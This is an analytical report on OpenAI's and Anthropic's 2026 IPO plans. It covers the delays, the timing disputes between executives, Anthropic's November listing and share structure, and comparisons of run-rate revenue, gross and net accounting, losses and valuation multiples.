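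Most of the memo was about how staff should choose their work before then. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) describes a shift from expanding the user base to raising short-term revenue. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*, explains the memo's "time-discounted revenue" as the present value of future sales, so a dollar counts for less the later it arrives. At a discount of 20% a year, for example, $100 million of revenue two years away counts as about $69 million today. The coverage does not give the rate OpenAI uses.

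Constantin reports that Brockman also told staff to plan around six months instead of two years. Brockman's stated reason was that two years is "an eternity in AI." Projects that pay off within six months of December would also bring in money by mid-2027, early enough to appear in the accounts for a listing later that year, though Brockman did not make that connection in the published passages. He also asked staff to resist any pressures of public ownership that "get in the way of the mission."

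### The reasons for waiting

People at OpenAI and anonymous sources have given at least seven reasons for not listing in 2026. Only two came from the company or a named executive speaking publicly.

| Reason for waiting | Whose reason | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Some plans are easier for a private company | OpenAI | Company statement, 8 June |
| Safety and alignment work | Altman | Recorded interview, September |
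| AI might soon improve itself rapidly | Altman | Leaked message to staff, June |
| Unready for public reporting | Friar | Unnamed people, April |
| Risk from spending commitments | Friar | One unnamed person, April |
| A $1 trillion valuation | Altman | Unnamed people, June |
| SpaceX's falling shares and volatile technology stocks | OpenAI's advisers | Unnamed people, June |

Anonymous sources mostly gave financial reasons for the delay, while people speaking on the record mostly gave other reasons. Securities law may explain part of the difference. A chief executive who said publicly that he was waiting for a $1 trillion valuation would be talking up shares he planned to sell, which the quiet-period rules discourage. Altman's silence about price in September is therefore weak evidence that price did not matter.

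Garfinkle's headline, that "markets aren't the culprit," reflects Altman's account. He told Fortune that, "given everything happening with safety," it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public," and that OpenAI had work to do on alignment, or getting AI systems to act as people intend. Shortly before the interview, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about AI, prompting calls to slow its development. OpenAI had itself slowed the scaling of its models in August. But the reports of a delay to 2027 had appeared eleven weeks before the interview, and the accounts of the Times story mention price and markets, not safety. Safety may explain why Altman ruled out 2026 so plainly in September, but it does not explain why OpenAI was already leaning toward 2027 in June.

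His message about self-improving AI makes the September explanation more credible, because it shows he was making a similar argument before the markets turned. By 10 June, before SpaceX's shares began trading, he had told staff that a period of rapid change in the technology might be a good time to stay private. The argument is hard to check, though, because it depends on how fast OpenAI's leaders expect the technology to advance.

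The valuation is the most specific of the reasons given anonymously. Investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before they put in $122 billion in March, which made it $852 billion afterward. Quartz compares $1 trillion with the lower figure and finds a gap of nearly $270 billion. The fairer comparison is with $852 billion, because a buyer in the IPO would be paying for a company that already had the March money. That valuation needed to rise by about 17% to reach $1 trillion.

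In *OpenAI*, a July note for the research firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) argues that only price was left to settle and that "the constraint was never about readiness." OpenAI had filed its draft, hired its banks and beaten Musk in court. Rolfes reasons that the company would have gone ahead if it had believed investors would value it at $1 trillion, so its decision to wait shows that management expected less.

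His argument about price is persuasive, but his conclusion about readiness does not follow. A company can submit a draft S-1 while its internal controls are still poor, and it normally does not have to publish a formal assessment of those controls until its second annual report after listing. The June filing therefore could not have settled Friar's objection. Brockman's remark in November that OpenAI would be ready in 2027 fits her view better than Rolfes's, because it suggests the company was not fully ready in 2026.

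Later events also suggest that price was not the only reason for the delay. By November, according to Kitson, OpenAI was discussing a private funding round that could value it at more than $1.4 trillion. If reaching a $1 trillion valuation had been the only obstacle, those talks should have revived interest in an earlier listing, and there is no sign that they did. But the investors had not yet paid, and by early December OpenAI was struggling to close a smaller round at $1.25 trillion, according to Constantin.

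Rolfes adds a reason that nobody at OpenAI has given. A prospectus in the fall of 2026 would have shown OpenAI's full-year 2025 results, including an operating loss of about $21 billion, just as Anthropic was reporting its first operating profit. A 2027 prospectus could lead with 2026 results. This is his analysis, not a report of what OpenAI's leaders discussed, but they would have known how the two companies' results would compare.

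OpenAI had committed to buying an enormous amount of computing power, and Friar and Altman disagreed about what that meant for the timing of an IPO. Friar saw it as a reason to wait, according to The Information, because she was not sure that revenue would grow fast enough to cover the bills. Altman had been saying since October 2025 that the need for capital made an IPO likely, and in June he told staff that this need might bring the date forward. An IPO would raise money to meet the commitments, but it would also require OpenAI to disclose them in a public prospectus.

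### Whether August's date was new

Friar had reportedly given associates 2027 as the listing year in October 2025, and the Times had reported eight weeks before the August meeting that OpenAI had returned to that date. Some outlets still treated "2027, or sooner" as the first date the company had set. The new development in August was that a senior executive gave the year to the whole staff.

Friar also gave the company more time than Altman had. His "within the next year" ended in June 2027, while her timeline allowed a listing as late as December 2027. None of the coverage appears to mention the extra half-year, and she may not have intended a change.

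Altman had wanted to list in 2026 and accepted 2027, but he had made most of that concession by the end of June. Rolfes describes an "eight-month argument" between Altman and Friar that SpaceX's falling shares settled. This overstates how long they are known to have disagreed, since the first reports of a disagreement came in April. In Reuters' October account, Friar was describing the company's target, not arguing with Altman about it, and Altman said on a podcast in December that he did not know whether OpenAI would list in 2026. He had also begun to loosen his timetable in the Slack message, before SpaceX shares started trading.

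There is also no evidence that Friar persuaded him. According to the Times, he chose 2027 because he would not accept a lower price, and price was not one of her reported objections. They could have both settled on 2027 while still disagreeing about whether the company had been ready to list earlier.

The date Friar gave staff in August is best understood as a restatement of OpenAI's June position. Her "or sooner" kept open the option of listing earlier, which the company had claimed when it filed. Altman ruled out a 2026 listing in his Fortune interview, 23 days after Friar's remarks.

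## How Anthropic's listing moved from September to November 2026

Friar told OpenAI's staff that Anthropic might list in September, but the listing slipped to late October and then to November. Until the roadshow, nearly all public information about the timing came from unnamed sources.

### What supported a September date

Anthropic announced its draft S-1 on 1 June, a week before OpenAI announced its own. In the notice, Anthropic (2026) named no month and said that the offering would "depend on market conditions and other factors." Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) noted that Anthropic might overtake OpenAI and gave the fall as the earliest time for a debut, so September was at the early end of the range from the start.

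By August, Anthropic was briefing investors. Its CFO, Krishna Rao, declined to commit to a valuation at these meetings, according to Wiredesk's *Anthropic files confidential S-1 for IPO, plans super-voting shares to shield founders* (2026), a digest of other outlets' stories. The briefings show that Anthropic was seriously preparing to list, but they give little indication of which month it would do so, since it held another investor day in October.

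Wiredesk also wrote on 22 August that Anthropic could list as soon as the end of that month. The 15-day rule made this impossible, because even an S-1 published that day would not have allowed a roadshow before 6 September. Wiredesk probably confused listing with filing, since Bloomberg had reported on 20 August that Anthropic hoped to file by the end of the month. A public filing on 31 August would have led to a first trade on 24 September at the pace Anthropic later kept.

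The best evidence that Anthropic planned a September listing comes from the Reuters story that reported the delay. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters on Friday 4 September that the prospectus had been due as early as the following week, according to Gulf Times' reprint, *Anthropic IPO launch said to shift towards mid-October* (2026). If Anthropic had published it on Tuesday 8 September, the day after Labor Day, and moved at the pace it later followed, trading would have begun on 2 October, or on 30 September with a slightly shorter roadshow. The plan had already slipped by about a week since Bloomberg's report, but it was a real plan, and September was a reasonable month for Friar to name on 19 August.

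### Two delays

Reuters' sources said Anthropic would now publish its prospectus in late September, start marketing the shares in mid-October at the earliest, and finish the listing days before the US midterm elections on 3 November. They warned that the timing could change again. Anthropic and its banks declined to comment.

None of the sources directly explained the delay, but one said Anthropic was still arranging a $15 billion revolving credit facility, a bank loan that a company can draw on and repay as needed. Analysts, including some from the lending banks, would meet the company only after that. Companies usually publish the prospectus a few weeks after those meetings, although the source expected Anthropic to need less time because the analysts already knew it well. A late loan would have delayed both steps. The SEC's review may also have contributed, since Reuters listed regulatory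 reviews among the common causes of such changes, but outsiders could not see how far that review had progressed.

The second delay came within three weeks. On 21 September, journalists reported that Anthropic now planned to list in November so that it could show investors its third-quarter results. Eight days later, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* that the IPO could follow the midterms "after several delays." In *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, Almazora (2026) also expected a listing after the elections.

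The reported reason makes sense, because Anthropic was on course for an adjusted operating profit in the third quarter. But accounting deadlines would have favored a delay whatever the results. Anthropic could use its accounts to 30 June only until 12 November. Once it had given up on listing before the election, it had about seven trading days left to sell shares using those accounts. After that it needed third-quarter figures, so it is hard to tell how far showing them was a choice.

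Anthropic saved some time by publishing its S-1 on 26 October with the older accounts. By 2 November it had added third-quarter results, which Fortune reported showed slower growth and higher costs. The addition did not restart the 15-day wait. If Anthropic had held back the S-1 until 2 November, the same pace would have put its first day of trading on Thanksgiving, 26 November, when US exchanges are closed.

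### The leaked prospectus

Newspapers had printed leaked figures from Anthropic's prospectus on 29 September, four weeks before Anthropic published it. Reuters and the Financial Times had obtained details of the confidential filing and published them late on Monday 28 September, Deutscher (2026) explained the next day in *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth*. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, wrote that the prospectus was not yet public and that the Reuters reporter Echo Wang had reviewed the draft. Nobody has reported who leaked it, and Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters.

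Friar had said Anthropic might take the public step in September. It did not, but some headlines could have led readers to think it had. Almazora's refers to a "landmark IPO filing" without mentioning a leak.

It is less clear which version of the draft leaked. Deutscher dates the document to June, which fits the figures Dina and Nolan took from Reuters, as these run only to the end of 2025. But Deutscher also repeats a second-quarter sales figure from the Financial Times, and a draft submitted on 1 June could not have contained results for a quarter that ended on 30 June. The newspaper must have seen a later revision or got the number elsewhere. The leaked revenue figure for 2025 did match the one in the public S-1.

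An earlier leak also proved accurate. In August, Wiredesk had relayed a report that Anthropic was preparing extra voting rights for its co-founders, including Dario Amodei, who owned only about 2% of the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out how this works:

- The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each.
- A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters.
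- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects the directors who form a majority of the board.

People who bought shares in the IPO therefore cannot outvote the founders or choose most of the directors, however many shares they own.

### Objections and a falling market

The most extreme financial objection came from the research firm New Constructs, which said in October that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). That is about a tenth of the valuation at which Anthropic sold its shares. The same month, Senator Elizabeth Warren warned in a letter to Dario Amodei that the IPO could bring volatility and risk into the financial system (Stan). Her party won control of both chambers of Congress a few weeks later, which gave the letter more weight.

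Other critics objected on safety grounds. When Anthropic published the S-1, CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO as it competes for AI dominance* described the company as "barreling ahead" despite growing concern about AI going rogue. Critics could also point to an amendment to the filing, in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of AI dramatically accelerating AI progress, which is roughly a doubling of the pace. Anthropic added that no current model had met it.

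On 18 November, the day Anthropic set its IPO price, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the physicist Max Tegmark and others signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The nonprofit Center for AI Safety organized the statement, which accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters the next day.

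The stock market was a more immediate problem for the sale. On 5 November, two days after the midterms, the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. In *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, Nolan (2026) puts the single-day loss of market value at nearly $2.5 trillion and attributes the sell-off to fears that the Democrats' gains would bring stricter regulation and closer scrutiny of data centers. Reuters also reported that investors worried about how companies would finance their AI spending and whether it would pay off.

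On Monday 9 November, shares in Nvidia, one of the companies about to buy Anthropic stock, fell by more than 4%. The chipmaker's board had opened an independent investigation after reports that Chinese intelligence had targeted its chief executive.

Anthropic opened its roadshow the next morning. Parekh reports that one set of terms went to banks late on Monday, and that Anthropic replaced it within hours with a slightly smaller and cheaper offer. At $78 a share, the top of the final range, Anthropic would be valued at up to $1.4 trillion. News reports in September had mentioned a valuation of $2 trillion or more.

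The November sell-off explains only part of that gap. Some investors had already wanted a valuation of $1.5 trillion at the October investor day, before the market's worst fall. The $2 trillion figure came from unnamed people before any bank had begun to collect orders, so there is no good evidence that Anthropic could ever have sold shares at that valuation. Still, the second delay probably hurt, because Anthropic would have finished its sale before the 5 November drop on the timetable Reuters reported in early September.

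### The sale and the first day of trading

Demand was stronger than the price range suggested. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) priced the shares at $83 and increased the number on sale from 825 million to 980 million. These changes brought the proceeds to $81.3 billion, 26% more than the original offer would have raised at the top of its range. SpaceX, the previous record holder, had raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News.

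Larger totals also appeared in the press, because Anthropic sold shares in three ways:

| Part of the sale | Shares | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Public offering | 980 million | $81.3 billion |
| Extra shares under the banks' option | 147 million | $12.2 billion |
| Private sale to seven companies | 313 million | $26.0 billion |
| Total | 1,440 million | $119.5 billion |

Constantin's figure of $107.3 billion combines the public offering with the private sale. She wrote before the banks exercised their option, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November. Existing shareholders received about $2 billion of the total, and Anthropic received the rest, before fees.

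The seven private buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. They paid the same $83 a share as everyone else but received non-voting shares. Google, Microsoft and Broadcom also have contracts to supply Anthropic with computing or equipment worth tens of billions of dollars or more, so some of what they invested may return to them as revenue. Their purchases are therefore weaker evidence of what the shares are worth than orders from investors with no such contracts.

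Underwriters usually sell about 15% more shares than the basic offering. They can buy the extra shares on the market if the price drops below the offer price, which helps support it, or from the company under their option to buy more if the price holds up. Anthropic's banks bought all 147 million shares under the option after a single day of trading, so they evidently saw no need to prop up the price.

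Trading that day was nevertheless volatile. The shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price. Grey markets, where traders bet on a share's value before it lists, had implied a 27% gain. By midday the price was about $107, and it closed at $97.17, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record* (2026). Anyone who bought at the opening price had lost 13% by the close. SpaceX's debut had been calmer. Its shares opened 11% above the offer price and closed 19% above it, while Anthropic's closed 17% above.

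Constantin reports that the Nasdaq Composite rose by more than 1% after Anthropic's shares opened, but the major US indexes ended the day at seven-month lows. Bob O'Donnell, an analyst at TECHnalysis Research, called the listing a critical step in reassuring investors about AI but "really just the beginning." The Nasdaq Composite fell again on 4 December, to 24,187, slightly below its 5 November close, according to Xinhua.

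### What the share price implied about Anthropic's value

Reports of Anthropic's value at the end of its first day of trading differ by more than $400 billion. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives the lower figure, while The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) gives about $1.75 trillion. Both use the same closing price, so the two valuations must be based on different numbers of shares.

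The price range from the roadshow produced the same split. Nolan's $1.4 trillion is a fully diluted valuation, which includes shares that do not exist yet but could, such as those that employees can claim under stock options. Dividing it by $78 gives about 18 billion shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Sets Preliminary $70-to-$78 IPO Range, Targets $1.02 Trillion Valuation* (2026) puts a much lower value on the same offer. If that figure also assumes $78 a share, it implies about 13 billion shares, presumably those already issued plus the new ones on sale. Applying the two counts to the later prices reproduces both of the conflicting figures for the close:

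| Share price | Value with about 18 billion shares (fully diluted) | Value with about 13 billion shares |
|---|---|---|
| $83.00 (IPO) | $1.5 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| $111.50 (open) | $2.0 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| $97.17 (close) | $1.75 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

Both counts are valid, but mixing them leads to mistakes. EconoTimes presents its $1.02 trillion as a fall from the $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion that Bloomberg said investors had discussed, which holds only if Bloomberg's range also left out the potential shares. Valuations in private funding rounds normally include them, so the fully diluted figure is the right comparison for Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May. On that basis, the valuation at the IPO price was about 55% higher.

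The first-day price is also a limited test of the objections to the listing. The public offering, including the banks' option, was only about 6% of the fully diluted shares. When so few shares are available, a modest number of eager buyers can set the price for the whole company. The debut showed that many investors disagreed with New Constructs, but not who was right or whether Anthropic was safe.

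### How Friar's forecast turned out

Friar was right about the order, but her date was about two months early. Anthropic's shares started trading seven weeks after the end of September. She had also told staff that Anthropic might make its filing public in the coming weeks, and it did so nearly ten weeks after her remarks.

The missed date does not show that Friar was wrong or badly informed. She had spoken only of "a chance," and Reuters' sources later described a plan that would have taken Anthropic public around the end of September. The first reported delay came 16 days after she spoke.

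Friar was right about which company would list first, but this is less impressive than it might seem because OpenAI chose its own listing date. OpenAI planned to list in 2027 unless growth kept accelerating, so Anthropic could miss September by three months and still go first. OpenAI also showed no sign of trying to use the delay to overtake Anthropic. Altman ruled out a 2026 listing a week after Reuters reported Anthropic's first delay.

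## How the two companies' revenues, losses and valuations were compared

In the week Friar told staff that OpenAI was running its own race, the press was comparing the two companies' results, and OpenAI was behind on most of them. OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $5.7 billion in the first, according to Long. Anthropic's revenue was about $11.5 billion, more than double its first-quarter figure. It was the first full quarter in which Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI.

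The companies differed even more in profitability. The Next Web, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, while Anthropic had made a small operating profit. OpenAI's revenue had grown by $1 billion and its loss by $3 billion, so its costs had grown by $4 billion in three months. Those costs include serving the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT for free.

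| Figures available in August 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Second-quarter revenue | $6.7 billion | About $11.5 billion |
| Growth from the first quarter | 18% | More than 140% |
| Second-quarter operating result | Loss of $12.3 billion | Small profit |
| Run rate | Just over $40 billion | Just over $65 billion |
| Valuation at latest funding round | $852 billion (March) | $965 billion (May) |

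Each valuation includes the money investors put in during that round, so the two are directly comparable. Anthropic's round raised $65 billion and closed days before its June filing, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). No auditor had checked any of the revenue, profit or run-rate figures in the table.

### How a $40 billion run rate fits $6.7 billion in quarterly revenue

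OpenAI's second-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $26.8 billion, far less than its run rate of $40 billion. Both figures can be right because they cover different months. A run rate is usually one month's revenue multiplied by 12, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. OpenAI's revenue in its latest month was well above its second-quarter monthly average.

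The 35% growth on Friar's slides implies a run rate of about $30 billion at the end of June. So about a quarter of the gap between $26.8 billion and $40 billion came from growth during the second quarter, and the rest came from the seven weeks before the meeting.

Growth of 35% in seven weeks is about 4.4% a week. At that pace, the run rate would rise 75% over a full quarter, to about $52 billion by the end of September. It would rise more than ninefold over a year, so a few good weeks are a poor basis for a long-term forecast. The run rate does not account for future growth, so it can understate the next year's revenue for a growing company and overstate it for one that is losing customers.

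The companies also calculate it differently. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes a Reuters Breakingviews description of Anthropic's method, which came from an unnamed person. Anthropic takes the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage and multiplies them by 13. It then adds 12 times its monthly subscription revenue. A company with $100 million in usage sales over 28 days and $50 million a month in subscriptions would report:

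(13 × $100 million) + (12 × $50 million) = $1.9 billion

Using 28 days has a practical advantage. The period always contains four weekends, when businesses probably use less AI, whereas calendar months vary.

OpenAI's method is less clear. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that the company combines income from active subscriptions with a yearly projection based on recent usage. But Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI declined to explain its calculation to Fortune.

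Anthropic's run rate of $65 billion was about sixteen times its July 2025 run rate of about $4 billion. The Next Web wrote that it was about seven times the run rate a year earlier, but that is the growth since the end of 2025, when the run rate was about $9 billion.

### What investors paid for each dollar of sales

Dividing a company's valuation by its run rate shows how much investors are paying for each dollar of annual sales. On the August figures, OpenAI's multiple was 21 and Anthropic's was 15. But these multiples compare spring valuations with summer sales, and both companies had grown a great deal in between.

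| Valuation divided by | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| August run rate | 852 ÷ 40 = 21 | 965 ÷ 65 = 15 |
| Second-quarter revenue × 4 | 852 ÷ 26.8 = 32 | 965 ÷ 46.2 = 21 |
| Sales when the round closed | 852 ÷ 22.8 = 37 | 965 ÷ 47 = 21 |

The bottom row is the closest to what investors knew when they agreed on the price. For Anthropic, it uses the $47 billion run rate that Futurum Group gives for late May. For OpenAI, it uses first-quarter revenue times four, which probably makes the multiple slightly too high because sales grew during the quarter.

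OpenAI's investors paid more per dollar of sales on every measure, even though Anthropic was growing faster and losing less. They may have been paying for ChatGPT's large audience, which could bring in more revenue later. But part of the difference in price comes from how the companies count their sales.

### Gross and net revenue

Customers can buy both companies' AI through cloud providers, which keep a share of the price. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, uses a $100 sale to explain how the companies record this revenue, drawing on the accounting professor Francine McKenna. Anthropic can use gross accounting, recording the full $100 as revenue and the cloud provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI uses net accounting for certain partner sales, so it records only its own share.

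Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them, according to an analysis by Reuters. On a $100 sale, that gives:

| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $84 |
| Partner's cut, as an expense | $16 | None |
| Left to cover other costs | $84 | $84 |

The choice of accounting method changes revenue but not profit, so it cannot explain why OpenAI loses so much more money. Both methods comply with US generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). McKenna says the methods differ because each company sees its role in the sale differently, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

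Futurum Group warned in June that gross accounting inflates Anthropic's revenue compared with companies that report net. The effect seems modest. Reuters found that partner sales made up half of Anthropic's revenue last year, and a 16% deduction on that half lowers the total by 8%. Taking 8% off Anthropic's second-quarter revenue leaves about $10.6 billion. Even if every sale had gone through a partner, the net figure would be $9.7 billion, still about 45% more than OpenAI's, so Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI under either method.

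### How OpenAI's $70 billion became $50 billion

In September, Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's run rate was about $70 billion. Readers comparing this with the $40 billion from August could have concluded that sales had risen 75% in a few weeks.

On 8 October the Financial Times reported a much lower figure, and a source confirmed to Reuters that OpenAI had told investors its September run rate was almost $50 billion. According to Mills, the higher number, which OpenAI had given investors at a separate event, was an attempt to "gross up" its revenue using Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies directly. The press had reported this gross figure as if it continued the earlier net ones, so the $20 billion difference was not a fall in OpenAI's sales.

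The size of the adjustment is harder to explain. Switching Anthropic to net accounting lowers its revenue by about 8%, but switching OpenAI to gross raised its run rate by 40%, or $20 billion, to $70 billion. Partners' cuts would have to equal about 29% of OpenAI's gross sales to account for the whole increase. Because OpenAI also sells directly, either partners kept an even larger share of the sales they handled, well above the 16% Anthropic pays, or the $70 billion included something else. Reuters' source said only that the discrepancy came "mainly" from the attempt at a comparison.

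Anthropic later reported a run rate of about $81 billion as of 31 October in an SEC filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That was about 16% more than OpenAI's $70 billion. On a net basis, Anthropic's run rate was about $75 billion and OpenAI's about $50 billion, a lead of nearly 50%. OpenAI had good reason to want investors to see the gross comparison, in which Anthropic's lead was smaller.

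### The third quarter

Anthropic's public S-1 replaced the leaked figures on 26 October, and the company added its third-quarter results a week later. Second-quarter revenue was $11,555 million, which explains why some reports said $11.5 billion and others $11.6 billion. The operating profit that the press had called small was $974 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

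Mills had cautioned in October that the profit Anthropic reported to investors left out stock-based pay, the shares and options given to employees. The filing settled that doubt, since its $974 million profit was calculated after deducting that cost.

OpenAI's third-quarter results leaked from a call with investors on 10 November. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* first reported the revenue figure. The table combines these reports with Anthropic's filing. Anthropic's first-quarter figures are its first-half totals minus its second-quarter figures.

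| 2026, all unaudited | OpenAI revenue | OpenAI operating result | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $5.7 billion | −$9.3 billion | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $6.7 billion | −$12.3 billion | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $10.0 billion | −$13.5 billion | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

OpenAI's loss grew from the second quarter to the third, with or without stock-based pay. Most reports gave the third-quarter loss as $10.9 billion, an adjusted figure that excludes this pay. The adjusted loss for the second quarter was $10.1 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Stock-based pay in the third quarter came to $2.6 billion, according to the Chinese financial portal Jinrongjie (金融界) in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Adding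 it back gives a loss of $13.5 billion, the figure Landymore reports, which is comparable with the $12.3 billion from August.

OpenAI's adjusted loss grew more slowly than its revenue. The loss was about $1.50 for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter and $1.09 in the third. That was progress for a company still cutting its prices, but OpenAI remained far from covering its costs.

According to the filing, Anthropic returned to an operating loss for two main reasons. It spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones, and took a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's adjusted operating margin,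 which excludes both stock-based pay and the charitable charges, fell from 19% to 15%. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue growth by about $600 million.

Anthropic's computing costs will keep rising. It had commitments of $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due in the next 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The $70 billion is most of Anthropic's October run rate, so the company needs sales to keep growing to stay close to break-even.

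The same Associated Press story reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of the year, including a $94 billion accounting charge related to financing agreements. Nolan links most of the third-quarter net loss to the rising value of Anthropic's convertible notes, which are debts that can turn into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the shares it might owe, and it had to record the increase as a loss even though it paid out no cash. Its operating loss over the nine months was about $1.3 billion.

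Bloomberg's report, published in The Straits Times as *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), presented the quarter as a recovery for OpenAI while Anthropic was slowing. OpenAI's revenue growth had risen from 18% to almost 50%, while Anthropic's had fallen from 144% to 47%. Anthropic's quarterly revenue still rose by more in dollars, $5.4 billion compared with OpenAI's $3.3 billion, and its lead widened from $4.9 billion to $7.0 billion.

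In the spring, private investors had paid more for each dollar of OpenAI's sales than for each dollar of Anthropic's, but by December public investors were paying slightly more for Anthropic's. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or 25 times its $50 billion run rate. Anthropic's IPO price valued it at about 19 times its October run rate, and with the shares 45% above that price on 4 December, the multiple was about 27. If anything, OpenAI's multiple overstates what investors were willing to pay, because the company had completed only $11 billion of its round by early November and was struggling to raise the rest.

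### What auditors had checked

Audited figures exist for both companies only for full years, and the latest are for 2025. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI's audited statement leaked through Zitron and the Financial Times verified it. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion that year and lost $20.92 billion on its operations. Its net loss, which also counts items such as interest and tax, came to $60.4 billion. Close to half of its $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power.

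Anthropic's S-1 includes its annual accounts, which must be audited. The company had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026).

Anthropic lost more than $1.70 for every dollar of revenue that year, compared with $1.60 for OpenAI. The view that Anthropic is lean and OpenAI is wasteful is based entirely on 2026, for which there are no audited results.

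The unaudited figures also differ in reliability. Anthropic's quarterly results are fairly reliable because investors can sue if the numbers in its S-1 are materially wrong. OpenAI's results come from journalists' accounts of what it told private investors. The evidence for Anthropic was no better before its S-1 came out. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, Rolfes wrote that investors still lacked audited earnings, gross margin, cash flow and the share of revenue from the largest customers, among other things. Investors still lack this information for OpenAI's 2026 results.

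### Whether growth continued after Friar's slides

OpenAI's revenue kept growing at roughly the pace shown on the slides for the rest of the third quarter. Its run rate had risen 35% by the time of the meeting and reached about $50 billion at the end of September, roughly two-thirds above its June level. At the pace on the slides, it would have reached $52 billion. The business run rate had risen 50% by the meeting, and OpenAI later said it doubled over the whole quarter.

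The quarter's revenue also supports the figures Friar gave staff in August, so they did not reflect just a few unusually good weeks. A run rate that climbs steadily from $30 billion to $50 billion averages $40 billion a year, or $10 billion a quarter, which matches the revenue OpenAI reported to investors.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 3 December that OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November. One source said this was about 20% below the company's internal forecast, which implies a forecast of around $62 billion. If that forecast was for the end of November, OpenAI had expected growth of 25% in two months, which already allowed for a slowdown, since the third-quarter pace would have produced about 40%.

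The Journal's sources blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. Neither consumers nor businesses had increased their spending as much as the company hoped, according to Park (박, 2026) in the iNews24 article *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*. Forlini also points to strong competition, including a well-received new model from Google and Anthropic's hold on business customers. Friar could hardly have included any of this in her August presentation. The growth she showed came from a July product launch, and the disappointing fall launch seems to have helped end it.

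OpenAI told Fortune that it was "rapidly growing" into an "increasingly diversified business." It said advertising was "scaling rapidly," named cybersecurity as another focus, and repeated that its business run rate had doubled in the third quarter. These statements don't contradict the Journal's report. The doubling happened before the two flat months, and Park reports that ChatGPT's advertising run rate is $3 billion, only about 6% of the total.

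Friar's slides had also shown 20 million weekly users for OpenAI's coding and work products. Constantin reports that Brockman told staff in his December memo to stop chasing "proxy metrics" such as weekly users because these "require a second step to turn into revenue." Brockman was not referring to Friar's slide, though it included a metric of this kind.

OpenAI's next quarterly results could look strong even if its run rate has not grown since September. If the run rate stays at $50 billion through December, fourth-quarter revenue will be about $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter. Revenue for 2026 would then be about $35 billion, more than two and a half times the audited figure for 2025.

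## Whether listing second helps or harms a company

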